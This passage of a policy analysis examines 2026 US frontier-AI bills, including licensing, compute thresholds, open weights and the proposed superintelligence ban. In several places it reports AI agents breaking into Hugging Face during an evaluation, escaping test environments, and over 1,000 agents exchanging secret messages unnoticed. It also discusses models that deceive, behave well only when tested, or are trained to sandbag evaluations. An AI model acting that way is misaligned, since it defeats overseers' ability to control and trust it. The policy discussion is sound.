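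The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that each halving takes about 5 to 14 months, so the figure after three years could be between about 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25. Their data end in 2023, before developers began to spend heavily on training models to reason step by step, so the rate may have changed since.

As with the EU's threshold, the law eventually covers ordinary models. If a typical commercial model takes 10^25 operations to train and that figure triples every year, typical models will cross the threshold in just over two years. Smaller models that have the capability legislators were worried about remain exempt, and raising the threshold to spare ordinary models would exempt more of the models with that capability.

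Judging models by what they can do would avoid this conflict, but officials would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it. A practical compromise is to use computing power to decide which models to test first and let an agency add others that show dangerous capabilities. The agency could respond within months, whereas changing S.5616's definition would usually need 60 votes in the Senate.

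### Does the FDA model fit?

In a 2023 congressional hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the comparison works. Carpenter, a political scientist, has also studied the safety of drugs approved just before FDA deadlines.

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to stop a product based on the results. The tests inform the regulator's decision, and the need for approval leads companies to run more tests and follow the regulator's methods more closely. A company that plans to submit more products also has reason to keep the regulator's trust. Carpenter and Ezell identify the conditions that make this kind of regulation possible for drugs and examine whether they hold for frontier AI.

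| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Identifiable companies | Sponsors that register their drugs | A few large developers, but many companies that adapt and deploy models |
| Tests that can measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage | Harms that may never have occurred or that nobody has imagined |
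| Testing that outsiders can see | Registered trials, with outside scientists involved | Internal tests that companies may not document or share |
| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors and insurers mostly use approved drugs | Small or foreign developers may go unnoticed, although large training runs need large data centers |

Carpenter and Ezell add that drug regulation is easier because the industry has a manageable number of firms and doctors control how patients use the products. Few comparable professions or institutions exist for AI.

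How the product is defined affects every later decision. A tablet stays chemically the same after approval, but a model's user can retrain it on new data or give it software tools, either of which may change its risks. If every modification needs approval, the agency will have far too many applications, but if none does, a developer can get approval for a low-risk version and change it afterwards. Differences between versions also make it harder to combine safety reports, because an accident with one version may be weak evidence about another.

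Testing is an even greater difficulty. Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for and how to estimate their probability, whereas red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, tends to find the problems its testers thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the pre-2008 stress tests of financial institutions, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn that a model might behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

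Some problems are too rare for ordinary testing to catch. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, testers who run 20,000 conversations have only about an 18 percent chance of seeing it. If the model then handles 10 million conversations a day, the dangerous behavior will occur about 100 times a day. Drug trials miss rare side effects for the same reason, but a new drug usually reaches patients much more slowly than a model reaches users.

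A drug that fails its trials is fairly harmless if it is never sold, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some AI developers should need approval before a large training run, and not just before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by calling for rules on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Checking models only before public release would come too late to prevent accidents like this. The SAFE AI Act would instead require testing before a company uses a model internally.

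Even a well-established regulator may struggle to enforce its conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that by 2013 companies had fulfilled only 31 percent of their commitments to run further studies. Close oversight can also require a large staff. In bank regulation, American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. By comparison, S.5616 would authorize $50 million for its new office.

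Permits may still be workable despite these objections, and Carpenter and Ezell say the missing conditions could develop. An agency would already know whom to inspect because there are few leading developers. The weak tests are harder to fix, but a regulator could compensate by approving models for a few users at first and expanding access as evidence accumulates, much as drug companies test on small groups before large ones.

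### Open weights

Gradual release works only if the developer keeps control of the model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, no agency can recall the copies people make. By contrast, the FDA could stop legal sales of the drug Makena, although it took four years to withdraw it after it failed its confirmatory trial.

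Both S.5616 and S.2938 count publishing a model's weights as a release, so developers would have to meet the same requirements as for a model they keep on their own servers. But the same model poses different risks in the two cases. Suppose a model has a 0.05 probability of being harmful and doing damage of 40 a year, and otherwise brings benefits of 10 a year. Waiting a year for better evidence forgoes expected benefits of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If the developer keeps the model on its servers and the agency can shut it down after a year, the expected damage is 0.05 × 40 = 2, so approval is better than waiting. If the developer publishes the weights and the damage continues for 20 years, the expected damage is 0.05 × 40 × 20 = 40, so waiting is better.

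This example leaves out some benefits of open weights. Outside researchers can study the model closely, and small companies can adapt it without depending on its developer. The damage may also shrink as defenses improve. But an agency should require stronger evidence before allowing publication, because withdrawing permission later will have little effect. A law could let the agency approve a model for use on the developer's servers and decide about the weights separately.

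The problem gets worse as the computing threshold ages, because a developer might eventually train and publish a dangerous model with too little computing power for the law to cover it. S.5616 would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. It covers any large model that Americans can use, but a fine may not deter a company with no business in the United States, and blocking its website would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

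### Permits and presidents

Officials can revise a permit without a vote in Congress, so a president can more easily get it changed for political reasons. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member, the Supreme Court strengthened presidents' control over agencies that Congress had meant to be independent. The ruling weakens the protection that Blumenthal and Hawley hoped to get from an independent oversight body.

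*Slaughter* changes little for most of the other bills, because they put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which already answers to the president. Under S.5616, the president appoints both the under secretary who can block a model and the Secretary who hears the appeal. The Secretary may confirm or change a decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate", a standard that requires no new evidence. A president could use this process to favor a friendly company or delay the release of a critic's model.

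Judicial review does more to prevent needless license refusals than careless approvals. A company could challenge a refusal that had no reasonable basis, and the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would expressly allow a challenge in federal court. People who feared a model's effects would usually find it harder to sue over its approval, since they would have to show that the model was likely to harm them in particular.

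Congress could limit favoritism by setting criteria for approval, requiring the agency to publish its reasons and having career scientists make a formal recommendation first. The president's appointees could still reject the recommendation, as the DEA's administrator did with cannabis, but they would have to do it publicly. Publishing the reasons is harder for AI than for drugs, because a detailed explanation of how a model could help build a weapon might be dangerous.

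Officials may still use the power even if the statute leaves it out. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach to new models. If so, the alternative to a permit law may be informal approval without the deadlines and appeals a statute could provide.

### Build capacity first?

Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue for what they call radical optionality: governments should build the capacity to understand advanced AI and respond to it quickly before they restrict it heavily. Nobody yet knows which risks will be the most serious, and a law written around the wrong ones could be hard to change. Information, expert staff and emergency powers would be useful in many futures.

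Several bills contain parts of this plan. Under S.2938, the government would collect test results before Congress decided on permanent rules. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. It would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

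In the earlier worked example, allowing an activity with a 0.3 probability of being harmful, and banning it 3 years after the evidence arrived, had an expected cost of 60. If a well-staffed agency got the evidence after 1 year instead of 2 and acted within 3 months, the expected cost would fall to 12 × 1.25 = 15, below the 21 for the original permit regime.

But the same staff would also reduce the loss under the permit regime, to 7 × 1.25 = 8.75. With these benefits and damages, allowing the activity at first is better only if the probability of harm is below 0.2. If the harm is irreversible, the loss from it is still 240 however quickly the agency reacts. The example supports building capacity under either system, but it supports waiting to restrict only where serious harm is unlikely or a government can stop it in time.

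Supporters of immediate binding rules reply that companies are deciding for themselves in the meantime. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that developers write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Hashim and colleagues consider even the SAFE AI Act too slow, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

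Another reply, suggested by Carpenter and Ezell's account of drug regulation, is that the power to refuse approval helps an agency build capacity. An AI agency without that power might have to negotiate for information, unless the law required companies to provide it, as S.2938 would. Its warnings might also be ignored. The Shafer commission's report on cannabis had no legal effect, and the plan that S.2938 requires would have none either.

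The SAFE AI Act tries to meet both concerns. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a dangerous model almost immediately, while officials took longer to write the regular standards. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep humans involved in AI research. Those are broad powers for an agency that is still learning how to measure the risks, but neither using nor relaxing them would require another vote in Congress.

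### After the November elections

The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that it issued an executive order on superintelligence and announced an accord with industry in late September, while the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies in the accord are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

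Companies have also proposed or adopted limits. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and move past each limit only after showing their safeguards are adequate. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Companies can adopt such limits much faster than Congress can pass a law, but they can also drop them as soon as a competitor gets ahead.

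Congress remained far from agreement in the autumn. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed its leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By then, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations between Cruz and Klobuchar were at a standstill. Cruz said a committee could take up a bill only after the election.

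Democrats won that election and will control both chambers from January (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally succeed Cruz as its chair. In October she set out six principles for governing frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). A new chair could schedule the committee votes that never took place under Cruz.

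The new proposals are also stricter than those of the summer. In less than five months, the FRONTIER Act moved from disclosure and audits to a power to block models. States could keep stronger laws of their own under the SAFE AI Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Great American AI Act draft and the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would have overridden state AI laws to some degree.

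Dropping that provision may make it harder to win Republican votes, because a single national rule would have been one of the main benefits for companies and their allies. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who wants states to be able to set their own safeguards.

Any bill not passed by the time the present Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats will still need at least four Republicans to end debate on it, unless they change the 60-vote rule. President Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that he remained opposed to regulation.

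## Proposals to ban superintelligence and pause data center construction

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493) would forbid some AI models regardless of their test results, whereas the licensing bills would let a developer release any model that the government found acceptable. Superintelligence generally means AI that outperforms people at most kinds of intellectual work. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. In March, Sanders had introduced S.4214, which would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed a long list of protections. Congress has passed neither bill.

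### A ban, a pause and a permit regime

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a ban, a moratorium and a permit requirement. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on advanced AI systems. The bill's official summary defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). This matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk and is a tenth of the one in S.5616. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

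Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also require companies to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The bill would combine a fixed ban with case-by-case permits, as Britain's embryo law does.

| Part of the bill | Who could loosen it | On what showing | If the department is never staffed |
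|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Congress, by a new act | None specified | The ban continues |
| Pause on advanced AI | The department, by finishing its staffing and rules, or Congress | That the department is ready, not that the models are safe | The pause continues |
| Charters and approvals | The department, case by case | That the company and its model meet the department's rules | Nobody can get one |

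It is easier to check whether a department is staffed than whether AI is safe, but the people who control the staffing could lengthen or shorten the pause. The president would nominate the department's head, the Senate would vote on the nomination, and Congress would fund the department. A president who wanted the pause to last could leave senior posts empty, and either chamber of Congress could prolong it by refusing to pass the department's budget. If the president opposed the pause, he or she could end it by quickly appointing officials who would issue a few lenient rules.

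Such fights have happened before. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau had no confirmed director until July 2013 because Republican senators wanted changes to the agency first.

A large department also never stays literally "fully staffed" for long. If a department has 1,000 posts, 100 people leave each year and each replacement takes three months, about 25 posts are empty on an average day. To avoid lawsuits over this, the law would have to name someone who could certify that the department was ready.

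If the department took a year to hire its staff and then wrote the rules in the two and a half to four years that major federal rules have averaged, the pause would last three and a half to five years. But AI developers would want the rules finished because, unlike pesticide makers whose reviews run late, they would be losing money every month. That would give them a reason to supply information and accept rules they might otherwise fight.

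### What counts as superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill itself, introduced 20 days later, has a narrower definition, which according to Stan requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it compares with people at other things.

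Suppose officials compare a model with people on 100 tasks. It does better on 45, equally well on 15 and worse on 40. The September 3 definition would ban the model because it matches or exceeds people on 60 tasks, which is probably a broad range. The introduced bill would allow it because it beats people on fewer than half. If the next version beats people on six more tasks, for a total of 51, the permanent ban would apply.

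OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The term usually means AI about as capable as a person. If Brockman was right, the September 3 wording would have banned a product already on sale, while the later wording might have allowed it.

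Even the narrower definition leaves room for dispute over whom a model must outperform and how officials should count tasks. A model may beat the average person at most tasks long before it beats the best specialists. An official who counts mathematics as one task and each kind of office work separately will get a different result from one who does the reverse.

While leading models are far below the line, a capability definition places almost no restriction on developers, just as the 14-day limit barely restricted biologists when no embryo survived that long. It begins to restrict legal work as models get close, because developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. If a developer expects its next model to beat people on 45 of the 100 tasks, but could be wrong by 10 either way, the model might beat them on 55. To be sure of complying, the developer would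 have to aim for 40 or fewer. Supporters of the ban would welcome this margin, but it means that the ban would start to restrict developers well before anyone built a superintelligence.

A company near the capability threshold would also have reason to make its models look weaker than they are. It could train a model to do badly on the official tests, or sell several specialized models that each fall short of the threshold but together do most of what people can. A compute threshold is harder to evade this way, since a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing power it will use. But a capability definition continues to cover dangerous models as training gets cheaper.

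### Precursor characteristics and penalties

Despite its narrower definition of superintelligence, the bill may still cover many leading models, because it would also ban systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the term covers anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for use inside a company.

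Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the AI that leading companies develop today. Its best evidence is a statement in the sponsors' own press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI." Reason also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research.

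A court might read the trait more narrowly, as the ability to automate the whole research process, including choosing what to study. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But models already deceive people and hack, and a narrow reading of "automate" would not exempt a model with those traits.

The precursor list therefore changes how the whole bill works. A model that needs the department's approval is likely to be among the most capable, and so to have at least one of the banned traits. The department could refuse such a model but could not approve it unless Congress changed the law, so it might be able to permit very few frontier models.

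Sanders and Casar's outline of the bill would have the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to fix a banned model and apply again. The developer would have to prove that the capability was gone, which is difficult for something like deception because a deceptive model may behave well during the test.

The ban on possession could also hold back safety research. Testing ways to control a deceptive model requires having one. Unless the department could authorize researchers to keep dangerous models, they would have to rely on weaker ones and hope the results carried over. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes avoids this problem because it still allows developers to work on the underlying technology.

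Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Under S.2938, by contrast, the minimum fine of $1 million a day adds up to $365 million a year, which a company with $20 billion in revenue could treat as a business cost.

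According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is reckless, roughly, if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. This widens the safety margin around the ban, because a research director who thinks a new model has a one-in-three chance of showing a banned trait might commit a crime by training it, even while hoping the trait does not appear.

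Heavy penalties combined with vague wording also expose the ban to legal challenge. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a defendant could argue that the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence covers almost any improvement in AI. A court that agreed would loosen the restriction without a vote in Congress or any new evidence about safety.

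### A moratorium on data centers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S.4214, would restrict data centers rather than AI models. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use certain kinds of liquid cooling. From the day the act became law, no construction or upgrading of these sites could "commence or proceed", so work would stop on half-built centers and could not start on planned ones.

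The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective
- government policies prevent AI from displacing workers
- the public shares in the wealth that AI companies create
- later data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
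- communities can approve or reject these centers
- the centers receive no government subsidies and create union jobs with strong labor standards

Even a law that did all of this would not be enough. It would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over.

The express statement makes it clear whether the moratorium has ended. Without it, judges might have to decide whether a law really ensured that data centers wouldn't harm the environment, and developers could start building based on their own optimistic reading of the law. Moratoria with conditions often have this problem. But the express statement also makes the conditions political demands, with less legal importance than they appear to have. One Congress can't bind the next, so a later Congress could end the moratorium in a single sentence without meeting any of the conditions. Until a law expressly ends it, the moratorium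 would continue even if Congress had met all of them.

The demands could still have an effect. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors said the moratorium would allow time to create strong federal safeguards. The moratorium would also give the sponsors bargaining power. Suppose a senator whose vote is needed values new data centers at 10 and an AI approval law at −4. At present, the senator gets the data centers without the law and has no reason to vote for it. Under the moratorium, the senator must choose between neither, worth 0, and both, worth 10 − 4 = 6, and so votes for both. The 1992 ruling on the Delaney Clause had a similar effect by leaving farmers and food companies in need of a new law.

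The same bargaining power could keep the moratorium in place for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. A senator who simply dislikes data centers would rather keep the moratorium than accept any deal, and 41 such senators could block its repeal. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have both opposed data centers, so this group might include members of both parties.

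Evidence about AI safety would have almost no effect on when the moratorium ended. Even proof that advanced AI was harmless would not lift it, because most of its conditions concern jobs, power bills and the environment. The Energy Secretary would have to report every quarter on 11 subjects for each data center, including its water use, noise and wages, but none of the 11 covers what the models trained there can do. The reports could help Congress decide how to regulate data centers, but they would be of little use in deciding whether to slow down AI.

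The moratorium would also restrict AI only indirectly. Companies could continue training models in their existing data centers, and would get more from the same chips each year as their methods improved. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so a court might have to decide whether the term covers replacing old chips with new ones. If new chips do twice as much per watt, replacing every chip would double a site's capacity within the same power limit.

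To stop companies from moving their projects abroad, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws. *Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary, says the ban covers advanced chips and computing hardware, but the bill's definition also includes networking equipment and data storage. Few if any countries both give local communities a veto over data centers and share AI companies' wealth with the public, so at first the ban would apply nearly everywhere. The Commerce Secretary could exempt a country by deciding that its laws were comparable. Nothing in the bill would end the export ban when the construction moratorium ended.

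A president or governor might instead try to pause some data centers by executive order. An order would be quicker to adopt and revise, and the same official or a successor could revoke it at any time. Companies might therefore keep their sites and staff ready until the next election, whereas they would have little reason to wait for the repeal of S.4214.

### Scientific consensus and public support

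The findings in S.4214 quote a public statement that proposed a different way of ending a ban. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the statement in October 2025. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea had "strong public buy-in".

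These conditions fit the reasons for the ban much better than union jobs or a fully staffed department. A government could loosen the restriction only once people learned to control such systems. The statement was a call to action, so it didn't need legal detail, and its brevity probably helped it attract signatures. As law, however, it would leave the most important points open, because it doesn't say who decides when there is a consensus or how many people can dissent. If the standard were agreement among 90 percent of AI researchers, and 15 percent thought that no method could ever control a superintelligence, the ban would be permanent whatever the other 85 percent found.

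One condition may also be met without the other. Most Swiss people surveyed still supported the moratorium on GM crops after the national research program had found no harm, so the moratorium would also have stayed in place under the 2025 statement's conditions. Requiring public support is defensible, because the public would bear the risks of superintelligence and should have a say in whether to take them, but it means that evidence alone could never end the ban.

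Congress could turn the idea into a workable law by specifying who decides. For example, it could ask the National Academies to report every two years on whether developers could build superintelligence safely. A favorable report would guarantee a vote in both chambers on lifting the ban, with no filibuster. The scientists' finding would have a definite legal effect, unlike the Shafer commission's report on cannabis, and elected representatives would decide whether the public accepted the risk.

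### The case for a ban

Regulation usually improves after mistakes, as American drug regulation did after the poisonings of 1937. Supporters of a ban doubt that people would get the chance to learn from losing control of a superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

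Small risks add up when a regulator makes many decisions. If each system it approves has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster after 50 approvals is about 40 percent. If better testing cuts the risk to 0.1 percent per system, the total falls to about 5 percent. But a regulator could hardly tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk when the disaster had never happened.

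Recent incidents support part of this argument. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover a July breach in which more than 1,000 of its agents exchanged secret messages. These cases are a good reason to restrict development as well as sales, but they are weaker evidence about whether developers could control a superintelligence, since nobody has built one.

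According to the same announcement, all three companies had promised to stop or pause development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, but none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. Anthropic has since delayed its next model, but no law would prevent it from resuming early.

Some people in the industry also want a ban. *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects superintelligence to go either "extremely right or extremely wrong". Employees who could lose money from a ban have no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, but the few who endorsed the bill may not be typical of their colleagues.

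Another argument for a ban is that a regulator that issues permits can gradually come to serve the companies it oversees. The FDA relies on fees from drug companies, and an AI regulator would depend on a handful of developers for access, data and perhaps future staff. A company could also keep applying until the agency approved it once. Under a statutory ban, it would have to persuade Congress instead.

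But legislatures also give in to pressure, as Virginia's did over police facial recognition. The Senate's 60-vote rule would make a federal ban harder to repeal, whether the reason for repeal was lobbying or new evidence.

Whether the ban should be permanent depends on whether safety can improve. S.4214 quotes Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Suppose superintelligence would bring benefits of 1,000 if it went well and do damage of 20,000 if it went badly. With a 10 percent risk, the expected value of building it is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 20,000 = −1,100, so a ban is better. If twenty years of research reduced the risk to 1 percent, the expected value would be 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 20,000 = 790, and keeping the ban would be a mistake.

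On these numbers, the best law is a ban that can be lifted once the risk has fallen, much as the 2025 statement proposed. Supporters of a permanent ban have to believe that the risk will never fall far enough, or that a government able to lift the ban would do so too early. The second belief is more plausible, because legislatures have often revised restrictions for reasons other than evidence. But a ban that also stopped the research that could reduce the risk would keep the risk at 10 percent, so the ban would always appear justified.

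### Objections and replies

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families (ITIF, 2026).

Sanders and Casar can reply that most of these benefits don't require superintelligence. Casar told reporters that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call, and companies could still build models below the compute threshold. This is a good defense of the ban on superintelligence, but it is much less convincing for the pause and the precursor list, which would affect general-purpose models that researchers could use now. A model with enough biological knowledge to help design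 a new drug may also be able to help design a weapon, and the bill would ban it for that ability regardless of its medical use. Castro was responding to the September 3 announcement, but the later change to the definition of superintelligence does not remove this problem.

ITIF also warned about American competitiveness. President Trump made a similar point at the United Nations later that month, saying that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. The United States would lose a one-year lead during a pause of three and a half to five years. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would begin whether or not any other country joined.

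Supporters answer that no one benefits from being first to build something that no one can control. That holds if the risk is as high as they believe. If it is lower, or if a rival government would take more risks than American companies, a pause in the United States alone could make the world less safe. The American pause could instead depend on similar action abroad. S.4214 quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as willing to support a slowdown on roughly those terms. But under such a condition, any major foreign government could prevent the pause by refusing to take part.

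The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was friendlier to the proposal than ITIF was. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

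One reply is that measured approaches had achieved little by then. Cruz had blocked the bill on early access to new models, and the Senate talks soon stalled. An agreement with China would also need an American law to enforce it at home. But Steinhauser's objection to the drafting has merit. A law could keep the ban on superintelligence and replace the precursor list with a duty to report the listed traits and a power to stop dangerous models, as in the SAFE AI Act. The department could then treat a model that writes useful research code differently from one that hides its actions from its developers.

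Reason reports that in November Casar himself raised the idea of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. He suggested that the restriction last until people had better control of the situation. A single ban would be easier to explain than a new department, and it would cover the process most likely to move too fast for a slow regulator. But the present bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. A new bill would have to distinguish an AI system that helps engineers from one that replaces them, and specify who decides when control is good enough.
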